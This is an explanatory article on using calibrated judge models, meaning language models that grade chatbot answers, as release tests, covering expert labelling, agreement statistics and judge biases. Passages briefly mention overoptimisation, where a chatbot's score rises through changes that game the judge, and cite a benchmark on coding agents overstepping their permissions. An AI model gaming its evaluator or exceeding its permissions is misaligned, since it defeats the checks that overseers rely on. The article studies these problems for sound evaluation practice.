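# Judge Models Calibrated Against Experts as the Release Test for Chatbots

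## How a judge model comes to decide a chatbot's release

A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) can answer the same question in many different words. Some of its answers are wrong, and some of those look right until a specialist reads them. Conventional software tests compare an output with the one correct output, so they work poorly on such varied answers. Many development teams therefore use a second language model to grade the chatbot. They write down what a good answer must contain, give the second model these criteria and the chatbot's answers, and count how many answers pass. If enough pass, they release the new version.

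The second model, the judge model, is a language model instructed to grade another system's responses. It follows written criteria, called the rubric, which human graders also use. An expert label is a qualified person's verdict on a response, usually just acceptable or unacceptable. That person might be a dietitian for a nutrition chatbot or a caseworker for a benefits chatbot. Teams usually cannot afford expert labels in bulk, so they use the judge model in place of the expert.

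### The development loop

Developers start each round of development by changing the chatbot. They may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions the chatbot receives with every question), swap the underlying model, or alter retrieval, the step in which the system looks up documents and passes them to the model. They then run the changed chatbot on a collection of questions and store its responses, which the judge model grades against the rubric. Developers read the failures, sort them by cause, and make another change to start the next round.

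The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes such a loop for the British government's chatbot. The team used judge models to measure answer quality while changing retrieval, question handling, prompts and guardrails (filters that block unsuitable questions and answers). Content designers and subject experts also read conversation logs. In each round, the team aimed to improve at least one of six criteria, including factual accuracy, without making the others worse.

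That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small open models and reran the same tests. In the worst case, answers that passed a check on citations and content fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Teams guard against such regressions with a fixed suite of cases that the chatbot used to handle well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a suite automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or document collection changes.

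Reading the failed answers tests the grader as well as the chatbot. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up around the model, it scored 95%. Developers find over-strict grading this way, but they don't see answers that were wrongly passed. A judge model can therefore stay too lenient for many rounds unless somebody also reads the passes.

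### Why teams use judge models

The most obvious reason to use a judge model is that it is cheaper and faster than people. According to rough figures Commey takes from earlier literature, people charge $1,000 or more to evaluate a thousand responses and take days, while a judge model costs $10 to $50 and takes hours. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge model took 22 seconds on average to evaluate a summary of clinical notes, while human evaluators took 600. At those speeds, evaluating a regression suite of 200 summaries after every change would take a person about 33 hours and the judge model a little over an hour. The gap widens with harder work. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, an expert needed more than an hour for a single comparison.

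No team will pay for 33 hours of expert reading each time someone edits a prompt. Without a judge model, the team would check a handful of answers and miss most regressions. The use of judge models for this seems to be widespread, although the available figure is second-hand. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran judge models in their integration and deployment pipelines, the automated systems that test and ship software.

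### From progress chart to exit criterion

A team also needs an exit criterion, the condition for ending a round of development and allowing release, which it sets before seeing the results. The main number in this criterion is the release bar, the minimum expert pass rate that the team will accept. The expert pass rate is the share of test responses that the experts would accept if they graded them all. Since they don't, the team gives the judge model a test set, a large collection of the new version's responses, and measures the judge pass rate, the share that the judge model accepts.

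Published guidance already uses judge scores this way. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives an example target for a summarising tool of at least 80% for coherence from a model-based grader on 1,000 held-out transcripts, alongside a conventional text-overlap measure. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a panel of judge models that helps decide whether changes to an anti-money-laundering system go live. The candidate judges are first compared with human pass/fail labels.

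Before a judge model's score decided releases, it was probably used to track progress, which can tolerate large errors in the score. Those errors are measured by sensitivity, the share of acceptable responses that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of unacceptable responses that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If experts would accept half of a chatbot's responses, this judge passes 90% of the acceptable half and 30% of the unacceptable half, or 60% overall. If a better version raises the expert pass rate to 60%, the judge's pass rate rises to 66%. The score correctly shows an improvement but understates its size. However, a team with a release bar of 60% would already have shipped the first version, even though experts would reject half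 of its responses.

A chart of the scores is useful if their errors stay roughly the same from version to version, but using a score as an exit criterion requires knowing how large the errors are. Meeting the criterion also ends the scrutiny, because the chatbot is then released, whereas a chart does not end it. Because the team repeats the loop until the score is high enough, each round is another chance to pass by luck, or through changes that raise the judge model's score without making the chatbot better for people. Raising a score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving is called overoptimisation.

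Komarla and Szymanski (2026) state the exit criterion as a formal rule in *MERCI Cards*. A version is released only if the average judge score and the average human score both reach their thresholds and each rubric criterion reaches its own minimum. They applied their framework to a system that drafts statistical evidence for challenges under California's Racial Justice Act. Between two versions, the average judge score rose by 0.21, to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average score from three experts rose by 0.10, to 0.88. On the three criteria about sample size, the judge model gave nearly full marks and the experts gave 0.80.

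The case is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it, because the three experts barely agreed with one another and the origin of the earlier expert scores is unclear, since the paper says the first round had no human review. The team did not release the chatbot. It had also set no minimum scores beforehand, which Komarla and Szymanski count as a finding in itself, because a team that picks its minimums after seeing the scores can choose ones that fit those scores.

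### A worked case

Suppose a team sets its release bar at 90%. Before trusting its judge model, the team has experts label 200 responses and runs the judge on the same 200. The responses, together with both sets of grades, form a calibration set. The verdicts are as follows.

| | Judge model passes | Judge model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 147 | 3 | 150 |
| Experts reject | 25 | 25 | 50 |
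| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The judge model passes 147 of the 150 good responses, a sensitivity of 98%, but fails only 25 of the 50 bad ones, a specificity of 50%. A common summary of the two is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.48. A perfect judge has a J of one. A judge with a J of zero passes good and bad responses at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information.

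The team now improves the chatbot, generates 1,000 new responses and has the judge model grade them. It passes 908, or 90.8%, which is above the release bar of 90%. The experts might still accept fewer than 900 of the 1,000, because the 908 passes include an unknown number of bad responses of the kind that this judge model misses half the time.

### Three things called calibration

The team should calibrate its judge model, but "calibration" refers to three separate operations in the literature.

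Practitioners mostly use "calibration" to mean tuning the judge by rewriting its prompt or adding examples until its verdicts match the experts'. hamel.dev's how-to guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, has an expert and a judge model grade the same cases and refines the prompt until they agree well enough. *TAG* (2026) adds that the tuning should preserve the expert's pattern of decisions and not merely maximise accuracy, because if the judge accepts what an expert would reject, the automated review no longer works as a quality gate. The tuning also has to be repeated, since agreement can fall when users, policies or cases change, even if the judge model stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift.

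Statisticians leave the judge as it is and correct its pass rate. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, then use them to calculate the expert pass rate that would have produced the judge's observed pass rate. Lee and colleagues do this with a formula that epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. In principle, a team can use a lenient judge model, provided it knows how lenient the judge is and the judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is well above zero.

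Machine-learning researchers often use "calibration" in a third sense, to mean that a judge model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the responses it gives a 70% chance of being acceptable, about 70% should turn out to be acceptable. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes judge models as systematically overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model estimated the probability that the first of two responses would win, for 490 pairs. Its estimates between 60% and 80% averaged 69%, but the first response won 46% of those pairs. Accurate probabilities let a team send the doubtful cases to a person. Researchers can adjust inaccurate ones afterwards, although *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an adjustment fitted on one task carries over to another.

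One of the three operations can succeed perfectly while another fails completely. In the worked case, the experts accepted 150 of the 200 responses. A judge model that gave every response a 75% probability of being acceptable would match that frequency exactly, but it could not tell a good response from a bad one. Tuning also interferes with correction, because a new judge prompt changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the old estimates no longer apply. A release decision depends mainly on the first two operations. Unless otherwise specified, calibration means measuring a judge model's errors against expert labels and adjusting the judge or its pass rate accordingly.

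### The MT-Bench result and expert work

The usual reference for trusting judge models is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics and collected answers from six chatbots. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better, and put the same question to GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of cases, and the raters agreed with each other in 81%. These figures exclude ties; with ties included, they drop to 66% and 63%. OpenAI still promises "over 80% agreement" in its guide, now with GPT-4.1 as the example.

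The study gave convincing evidence that a language model can approximate general preferences, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. But it does not validate a judge model for a release decision in an expert field, for reasons that have little to do with the model's age. Raters chose the better of two answers, but the better one can still be unacceptable. The agreement also rose from about 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, and successive versions of one product tend to be close in quality. Zheng and colleagues note that they emphasized helpfulness and largely neglected safety. In a small side test on mathematics, GPT-4 with the default prompt called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

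An overall agreement figure also combines the two kinds of error. In the worked case, the judge model agrees with its experts on 172 of 200 responses (86%), which is as good as the MT-Bench result, but it passes half of the bad responses.

Agreement has often been lower when researchers have compared judge models with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a judge model agreed with dietetics experts on 64% of overall preferences and with mental-health experts on 60%, while the experts agreed among themselves on 75% and 72%. The same judge model can also score close to human raters on one criterion and well above them on another. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot for university policies on a scale from 0 to 2. For groundedness, meaning that an answer keeps to the retrieved documents, the judge model averaged 1.667 and the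 human raters 1.632. For correctness, the averages were 1.442 and 1.240.

How closely graders agree depends partly on the rubric. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, an automated grader reached 96.2% agreement with human raters, who agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Its rubrics specify computed values within a tolerance, required fields and explicit formatting. Whether dietary advice suits a particular patient is harder to check, for both human and automated graders.

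## Practitioners' procedures for building a judge from expert judgements

Advice on building a judge model comes mostly from consultants and companies describing what worked for them. Some report how closely their final judge agreed with an expert, but nobody seems to have compared released products whose teams calibrated their judges with those whose teams did not. Small studies support some of the recommended steps, and the rest are based on practitioners' experience.

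### Husain's procedure

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up their tests, describes one such procedure in a step-by-step guide on hamel.dev. The first step is to find a "principal domain expert", the person whose judgement decides whether the product is good enough. Developers often take the role themselves or give it to their boss, which Husain calls "a recipe for disaster".

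The team then collects conversations that vary by feature, situation and type of user. For an online shop, the feature might be order tracking, the situation might be that a customer with three open orders asks where "my order" is, and the user might be new to the site. If there are too few real conversations, a language model can write the customers' questions, and the team feeds them to the actual chatbot. Husain finds that this works surprisingly well, but cites another practitioner's endorsement rather than a measurement.

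The expert gives each conversation a pass or a fail and writes a critique explaining why. Husain prefers two grades to a five-point scale because people can't say what separates a 3 from a 4, or what to do about a 3. The critique adds details that the grade leaves out. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a flight as requested without first asking for confirmation. The expert passes the response but notes the missing step in the critique. Husain starts with about 30 conversations and continues until new ones reveal no new kinds of failure.

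Before building a judge, the developers fix the obvious faults the expert has found. They then write the judge's prompt, which contains background on the subject, grading guidelines and several of the expert's graded examples with their critiques. They instruct the judge model to write its own critique before giving a verdict. Finally, they revise the prompt in rounds so that the judge's verdicts better match the expert's.

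Husain used this method at the software company Honeycomb, on a feature that turns plain-language requests into database queries. After three rounds, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with him about half the time. Husain doesn't say how many queries there were, and Carter graded them after receiving a spreadsheet with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter said reading the judge's reasoning had exposed inconsistencies in how he graded edge cases, so some of the agreement may have come from his grading becoming more like the judge's. That may have improved his grading, but a team that wants to measure its judge's errors should have the expert grade without seeing the judge's verdicts.

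Once the judge agrees closely enough with the expert, the team runs it on many more conversations and analyses the failures. In Husain's made-up example, the failure rate for order tracking when a search finds nothing is 75% for new users and 23% for experienced ones. Developers fix the most common causes first. They may add a specialised judge or an ordinary code check for a fault that keeps coming back. Husain repeats the expert review at intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the underlying model.

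Husain calls the judge a "hack" to get people to read their data, which he considers the main benefit. An exit criterion has a different purpose. *AI Evals*, a collection of advice by Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, warns that a team passing all its tests is probably not testing hard enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. This is sensible for a test set of difficult cases chosen to expose faults, but the pass rate on such a set does not estimate how often experts would pass the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions.

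### One expert or several

*Build an expert judge*, Google's guidance for web developers, recommends a similar procedure but regards three or more experts as the gold standard, with the majority deciding each label. Husain wants one expert because one person's standards are more consistent, whereas Google warns that a judge built on one expert inherits that person's biases. The experts label 30 to 50 samples and explain each verdict. Before anyone tests the judge model against them, they must agree sufficiently with each other, as measured by kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement due to chance. If they don't, they revise the rubric. A team with only one expert can have that person regrade a random tenth of the samples a week later, without seeing the earlier labels.

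A single expert is quick and probably good enough for finding faults. For a release decision, the team also needs to know whether other qualified people would reject what this expert accepts. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people to set criteria for a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. Two liked it when the chatbot opened with sympathetic small talk, while another wanted it to get to the point. A judge tuned to either view could agree almost perfectly with its own expert and still fail responses that someone with the other view would accept.

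The two guides also differ on how much a language model should help the experts. Google suggests that a model can save time by drafting labels for experts to correct. Husain and Shankar advise people to review at least the first 30 conversations unaided, because a model's early guesses can bias their judgement. Their caution matters more for a calibration set, where labels drafted by a model could hide the errors the team is trying to measure.

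Google scores the judge on how well it detects fails, using recall and precision. Recall here equals specificity, and precision is the share of the judge's fails that the experts also rejected. In the worked case of 200 responses, the experts had rejected 25 of the 28 that the judge failed, so its precision was 89% despite its low specificity. Google advises teams to set targets according to which mistake is worse. For example, it says the judge for an app that writes company mottos should catch every toxic motto, even if it also blocks some harmless ones.

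### Criteria that change during grading

Google has its experts write a strict rubric before they label anything. Husain and Shankar recommend waiting to write one, because reviewers checking items on a list overlook problems that the list does not cover. They give the example of a support chatbot that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might notice how frustrating customers find this process only after reading several conversations.

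The advice to wait is based on what *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls "criteria drift". The paper presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and then generates several candidate checks for them, either as code or as prompts for a judge model. The user grades some outputs in the meantime, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those grades. In a qualitative study, users broadly supported the tool, but their criteria kept changing. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen, so it is doubtful that anyone can write a complete rubric in advance.

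Gebreegziabher and colleagues observed much the same in their six participants, four software engineers and two doctoral students. Each spent 20 minutes thinking aloud while reading 50 of the hospital chatbot's outputs. They started from criteria they expected to need and added others when the outputs didn't fit. They also found it easier to recognise bad responses than to explain why they were bad. One participant objected to the phrase "it sucks" but struggled to turn the objection into a rule. None of the six took part as a clinician, so the study doesn't show whether experienced specialists change their criteria as much. The researchers also didn't ask for pass or fail verdicts, so the study gives no estimate of how many labels such changes would reverse.

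Drift is a problem for calibration because early and late labels follow different standards. If an expert becomes stricter halfway through, two similar responses can get opposite labels, and the judge model will seem wrong about one of them however it grades them. A team can avoid this by combining the two guides. Its experts read a batch of responses freely and finalize the rubric before labeling new responses for the calibration set. This takes more of their time, but otherwise the release bar would not represent a fixed standard.

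### Keeping some labels unseen

Developers put some labelled responses in the judge's prompt as examples and look at others while revising it. The judge will tend to do better on both than on new responses. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend labelling 100 to 200 responses for each kind of failure and dividing them into three sets: 10% to 20% for examples in the prompt, 40% to 45% for revising it, and 40% to 45% kept unseen until one final test. According to Bakshi's notes from their course, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 4 and Chapter 5 of the Course Reader* (2025), poor results on the revision set mean that the examples in the prompt do not generalise.

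A leak between the sets raises the reported agreement without improving the judge. Suppose a judge agrees with the expert on 80% of new responses. If 20 of the 100 test responses also appear in its prompt with the expert's verdicts, the judge can repeat those verdicts, which would raise measured agreement to 84%.

Repeatedly revising a judge against the same labels can inflate its measured agreement with the expert even more. Suppose developers test ten prompts on the same 40 responses and keep the best one, when each prompt's true rate of agreement with the expert is 80%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the chosen prompt would score about 89% on average through luck alone. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but developers need labels they haven't used before to measure it.

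Google also recommends a final test on unseen responses, but with only 15 to 20 of them. If a quarter of 20 responses are bad, the estimate of specificity depends on five responses, and each one shifts it by 20 percentage points. Google also suggests resampling the labelled data ten times to show that high scores are not luck. Resampling gives a rough idea of how much the scores depend on which responses were in the set, but it can't detect a prompt that fits those responses too closely, because every resample contains only responses the developers tuned on.

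To measure both kinds of error, Husain and Shankar recommend 30 to 50 passes and as many fails in both the revision set and the final test. If experts reject a quarter of a chatbot's responses, a random sample of 85 will contain only about 21 fails, so the team has to look for more. It can still estimate sensitivity and specificity if the added fails resemble those the chatbot normally produces, but the judge's overall agreement rate with the experts will no longer reflect ordinary use.

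### Learning each rater's standard

A tuned prompt gives one verdict per response, even when experts disagree. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) left the judge's prompt unchanged and trained a small neural network to predict, from the judge's answers, the rating a particular person would give. The researchers tested this on chatbot conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered nine questions about each conversation. One asked how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the others covered topics such as citations, conciseness and naturalness. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer.

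The network takes all these probabilities as input. Each layer uses the weights W + Wᵃ, where W is shared by all raters and Wᵃ is specific to rater a. The network can therefore learn how the nine answers relate to satisfaction from everyone's ratings, and how strict each person is from that person's own ratings. It outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 4, and the predicted rating is the average of the four scores weighted by those probabilities.

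Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 synthetic conversations. For the test, 13 of the annotators talked to the chatbots and rated 223 real conversations. The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square) in predicting these annotators' satisfaction.

| Method | Error on the four-point scale |
|---|---|
| Judge model's own satisfaction score | 0.901 |
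| Always guessing the average rating | 0.82 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.784 |
| Network using all nine questions, without rater-specific weights | 0.601 |
| Network using all nine questions, with rater-specific weights | 0.422 |

The correlation between predicted and actual ratings improved less impressively, from 0.143 for the judge's own score to 0.350 for the full network. The correlation and the error are also hard to reconcile. On the synthetic conversations, the correlation was 0.401 and the error 0.396, but a correlation that low should leave an error of at least 0.75 when ratings are pooled across all annotators. Perhaps the researchers grouped the ratings differently for the two calculations. Until that is clear, the correlation, though modest, is the safer measure of whether the method can tell a good conversation from a bad one.

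When the researchers gave the network the annotators' own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation rose to 0.717. The rubric therefore covered much of what satisfied people, and the judge model's answers were the weak point. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so a current model would probably answer better. Hashemi and colleagues did not test the trained network on other subjects, and they warn that it may fail when topics or users change.

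### Google's audit of a finished judge

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises a three-part method for auditing judge models that Google published in October 2026. First, the team tests stability by submitting the same response several times and checking whether the score changes. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. Second, the team compares the judge with human experts, using statistics that, like kappa, correct for chance. Third, the team uses several judges, either by giving each criterion its own prompt or by running at least two different models on the same response.

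Stability is the easiest of these to test, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that passes every response is perfectly stable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges and found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts could still be severely biased by the order of the two responses they compared.

The case for giving each criterion a separate prompt is stronger. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on one rule at a time and then on a larger set containing the same rule. When the verdicts differed, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set. In one example, a chatbot encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but none when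 it checked the full set. Larger sets made every tested model less consistent. Prompting judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. A team that puts its whole rubric into one prompt should also run each criterion alone on a sample of responses, to see how many failures the combined prompt misses.

Using several models is less dependable. Google suggests that disagreement between them can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. If two judges overlook the same wrong dosage, they agree and the error goes unnoticed. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

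Panels can still reduce false alarms, as they did at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the tools' output for problems such as risks to student safety. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. Even a fairly accurate judge can produce such a low figure when failures are rare. For example, if 10 of 100,000 messages are bad, a judge that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags will be correct.

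The MagicSchool team chose a suitable model for each judge, softened the rubrics, and ran each judge several times, flagging a message only if every run failed it. The share of flags that were correct rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. Because the set contained only egregious failures, it couldn't be used to test whether the softer rubrics let milder ones through. Analysts monitoring millions of messages may accept that risk, but a release test has to count the milder failures too.

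### Biases and how to test for them

A judge model can agree well with experts overall and still reward features irrelevant to the rubric, such as length or layout. During development, a new prompt often changes these features in the chatbot's answers, so the judge's pass rate can rise without any gain in quality, even if nobody is deliberately optimising against the judge. Teams can test for most of these biases by changing the irrelevant feature while keeping the content the same, then counting how many verdicts change.

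*Judging the Judges* (Soumik), a study of five judge models, found that formatting had the largest effect. The bias mostly favoured text with markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type, over plain prose. Its strength ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the models. To check for it, a team can strip the formatting from a sample of responses and have the judge grade them again.

Findings conflict on whether judge models prefer longer answers. In Soumik's study, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Norman and colleagues, whose judges included leading models of April 2026, found that length bias had almost disappeared. The difference may be due to newer models, or the two studies may have measured different things. A longer answer can also be better. When Soumik compared complete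 answers with truncated ones, every model chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A fair check for length bias is therefore to pad responses with repetition that adds no information. If a response that failed before now passes, the judge is rewarding length.

Order bias occurs when a judge comparing two responses favours one because of its position, such as by preferring whichever comes first. A team can check for it by swapping the responses and asking the judge again. Soumik measured an effect of at most 0.04, but Norman and colleagues found severe bias in some judges, so a team can't assume that its own judge is free of it. Direct scoring, as Yan calls it in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, avoids this form of bias because the judge grades one response at a time, as a pass or fail judge does.

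Judge models may also overrate answers from themselves or from related models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less prone to favour their own answers, and sometimes more prone. This bias is harder to test for because a related model's answers may really be better, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't prove bias. The team needs expert labels for responses from the judge's model family and from another family, so that it can check whether the judge passes a larger share of the bad responses from its own. It should do this before moving a chatbot to a model related to the judge. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher pass rate comes from better answers or from the judge's bias.

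Correcting for these biases helps some judges considerably. Soumik tested nine corrections, and the most effective raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points. The study's best combination of model and correction still reached only 71% agreement.

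## Measuring agreement between a judge and experts

In the worked case, the judge model agrees with its experts on 86% of responses but passes half of the responses they reject. Researchers use several statistics to describe how well a judge matches experts, and some reveal this weakness better than others. Statisticians devised some of these statistics to compare human graders and others to assess medical tests.

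### Agreement, chance and the two error rates

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. This lenient judge's raw agreement is 86%, but a judge that passed every response without reading it would still reach 75%, because the experts passed 150 of the 200.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

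Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned verdicts at random at their own pass rates. The experts accept 75% of responses and the lenient judge passes 86%. By chance, both would pass 0.75 × 0.86 = 64.5% of responses and both would fail 0.25 × 0.14 = 3.5%, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

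Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, and Dₑ is the rate expected if someone pooled all the verdicts and paired them at random. Unlike kappa, alpha works with more than two graders, missing labels and ordered scales. The lenient judge and the experts disagree on 14% of responses. Their 400 pooled verdicts contain 322 passes and 78 fails, and two verdicts drawn at random differ 31.5% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.56. Alpha and kappa are only roughly equal for two graders choosing between categories, although Norman and colleagues write that they coincide. Alpha is lower when the two graders have very different pass rates.

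Sensitivity and specificity keep the two kinds of error apart, and Youden's J (their sum minus one) combines them.

| | Lenient judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.48 | 0 |

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for all 21 of their judges. For example, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but much of it probably comes from ties. Their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas their kappa seems to include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when ties were included. If the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement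 is one third, and 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the 0.48 above. Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if researchers calculate both on the same items.

### Why kappa changes when the judge does not

Kappa depends on the chatbot as well as the judge. In the table, the lenient judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and only the share of responses that the experts accept changes.

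| Share the experts accept | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 86% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 98% | 97% | 0.39 | 0.48 |

If a team improved its chatbot from 75% to 98% acceptable responses and the judge's error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise but kappa would fall. This happens because the numerator of kappa, pₒ − pₑ, equals 2a(1 − a)J, where a is the share of responses that the experts accept and J depends only on the judge's error rates. As a approaches 0 or 1, the numerator shrinks towards zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns of this "high-agreement, low-κ paradox", which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990.

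The paradox can also be used to excuse a poor judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their permissions, the judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the low figures largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity can pull kappa towards zero but can't make it negative, because kappa always has the same sign as J. The judge probably missed the few violations that occurred, but so few cases are weak evidence of how it would perform on a larger sample.

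Researchers disagree about which measure of agreement to use when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa on the grounds that it is robust to the imbalance expected from mostly negative verdicts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for the same kind of data and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. These measures may be suitable for showing that human graders agree with each other, but they are poor checks on a judge model because, in the worked case, the judge that passes everything would score 0.50 on PABAK and 0.68 on AC1.

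### Choosing a judge by J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose judges by J. Their reasoning starts from what a judge does to a pass rate. If the experts would accept a share x of responses, the judge passes

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

For the lenient judge, the pass rate is 0.50 + 0.48x, where x is the expert pass rate. When the expert pass rate rises by 10 percentage points, the judge pass rate rises by only 4.8 points. The multiplier of x is always J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference between two versions. For reporting, Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It ranks judges in the same order as J, and random guessing scores 0.5.

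One example compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses, giving a Youden's J of 0.61. Judge B caught 57% of the violations and passed 92% of the others, giving a J of 0.49. Because violations were rare, B had the higher raw agreement, 90% against 85%. A team choosing by raw agreement would have picked B, which missed 36 of the 83 violations, over A, which missed 20.

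A simulation covered 100,000 choices among three judges, with each choice followed by a ranking of five chatbots. In 75% of the choices, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the chatbots best, compared with 68% for raw agreement. The size of the advantage may not carry over to real judges, because the simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from 0 to 1, which made half of them worse than guessing.

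The argument is convincing for comparing versions, but a release bar also depends on the pass rate itself, which J alone does not determine. Suppose one judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.50, and another has these figures reversed. Both have a J of 0.48. If the experts would accept 80% of a chatbot's responses, the first judge would pass 88% and the second 40%. A team can correct for these errors if it knows both error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J first because the correction divides by J and becomes unstable when J is small.

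Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because they consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the true answer is known. Expert labels are often less certain than a known answer, but J counts every disagreement with the label as the judge's error, even when a second expert would have agreed with the judge.

### Why rank correlation cannot validate a pass threshold

Some judges give scores rather than verdicts, and researchers often validate them with Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when the judge and the experts put the responses in the same order. Suppose the experts score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 4 the judge passes two responses and the experts pass only one. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, also doesn't change when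 the judge adds the same amount to every score.

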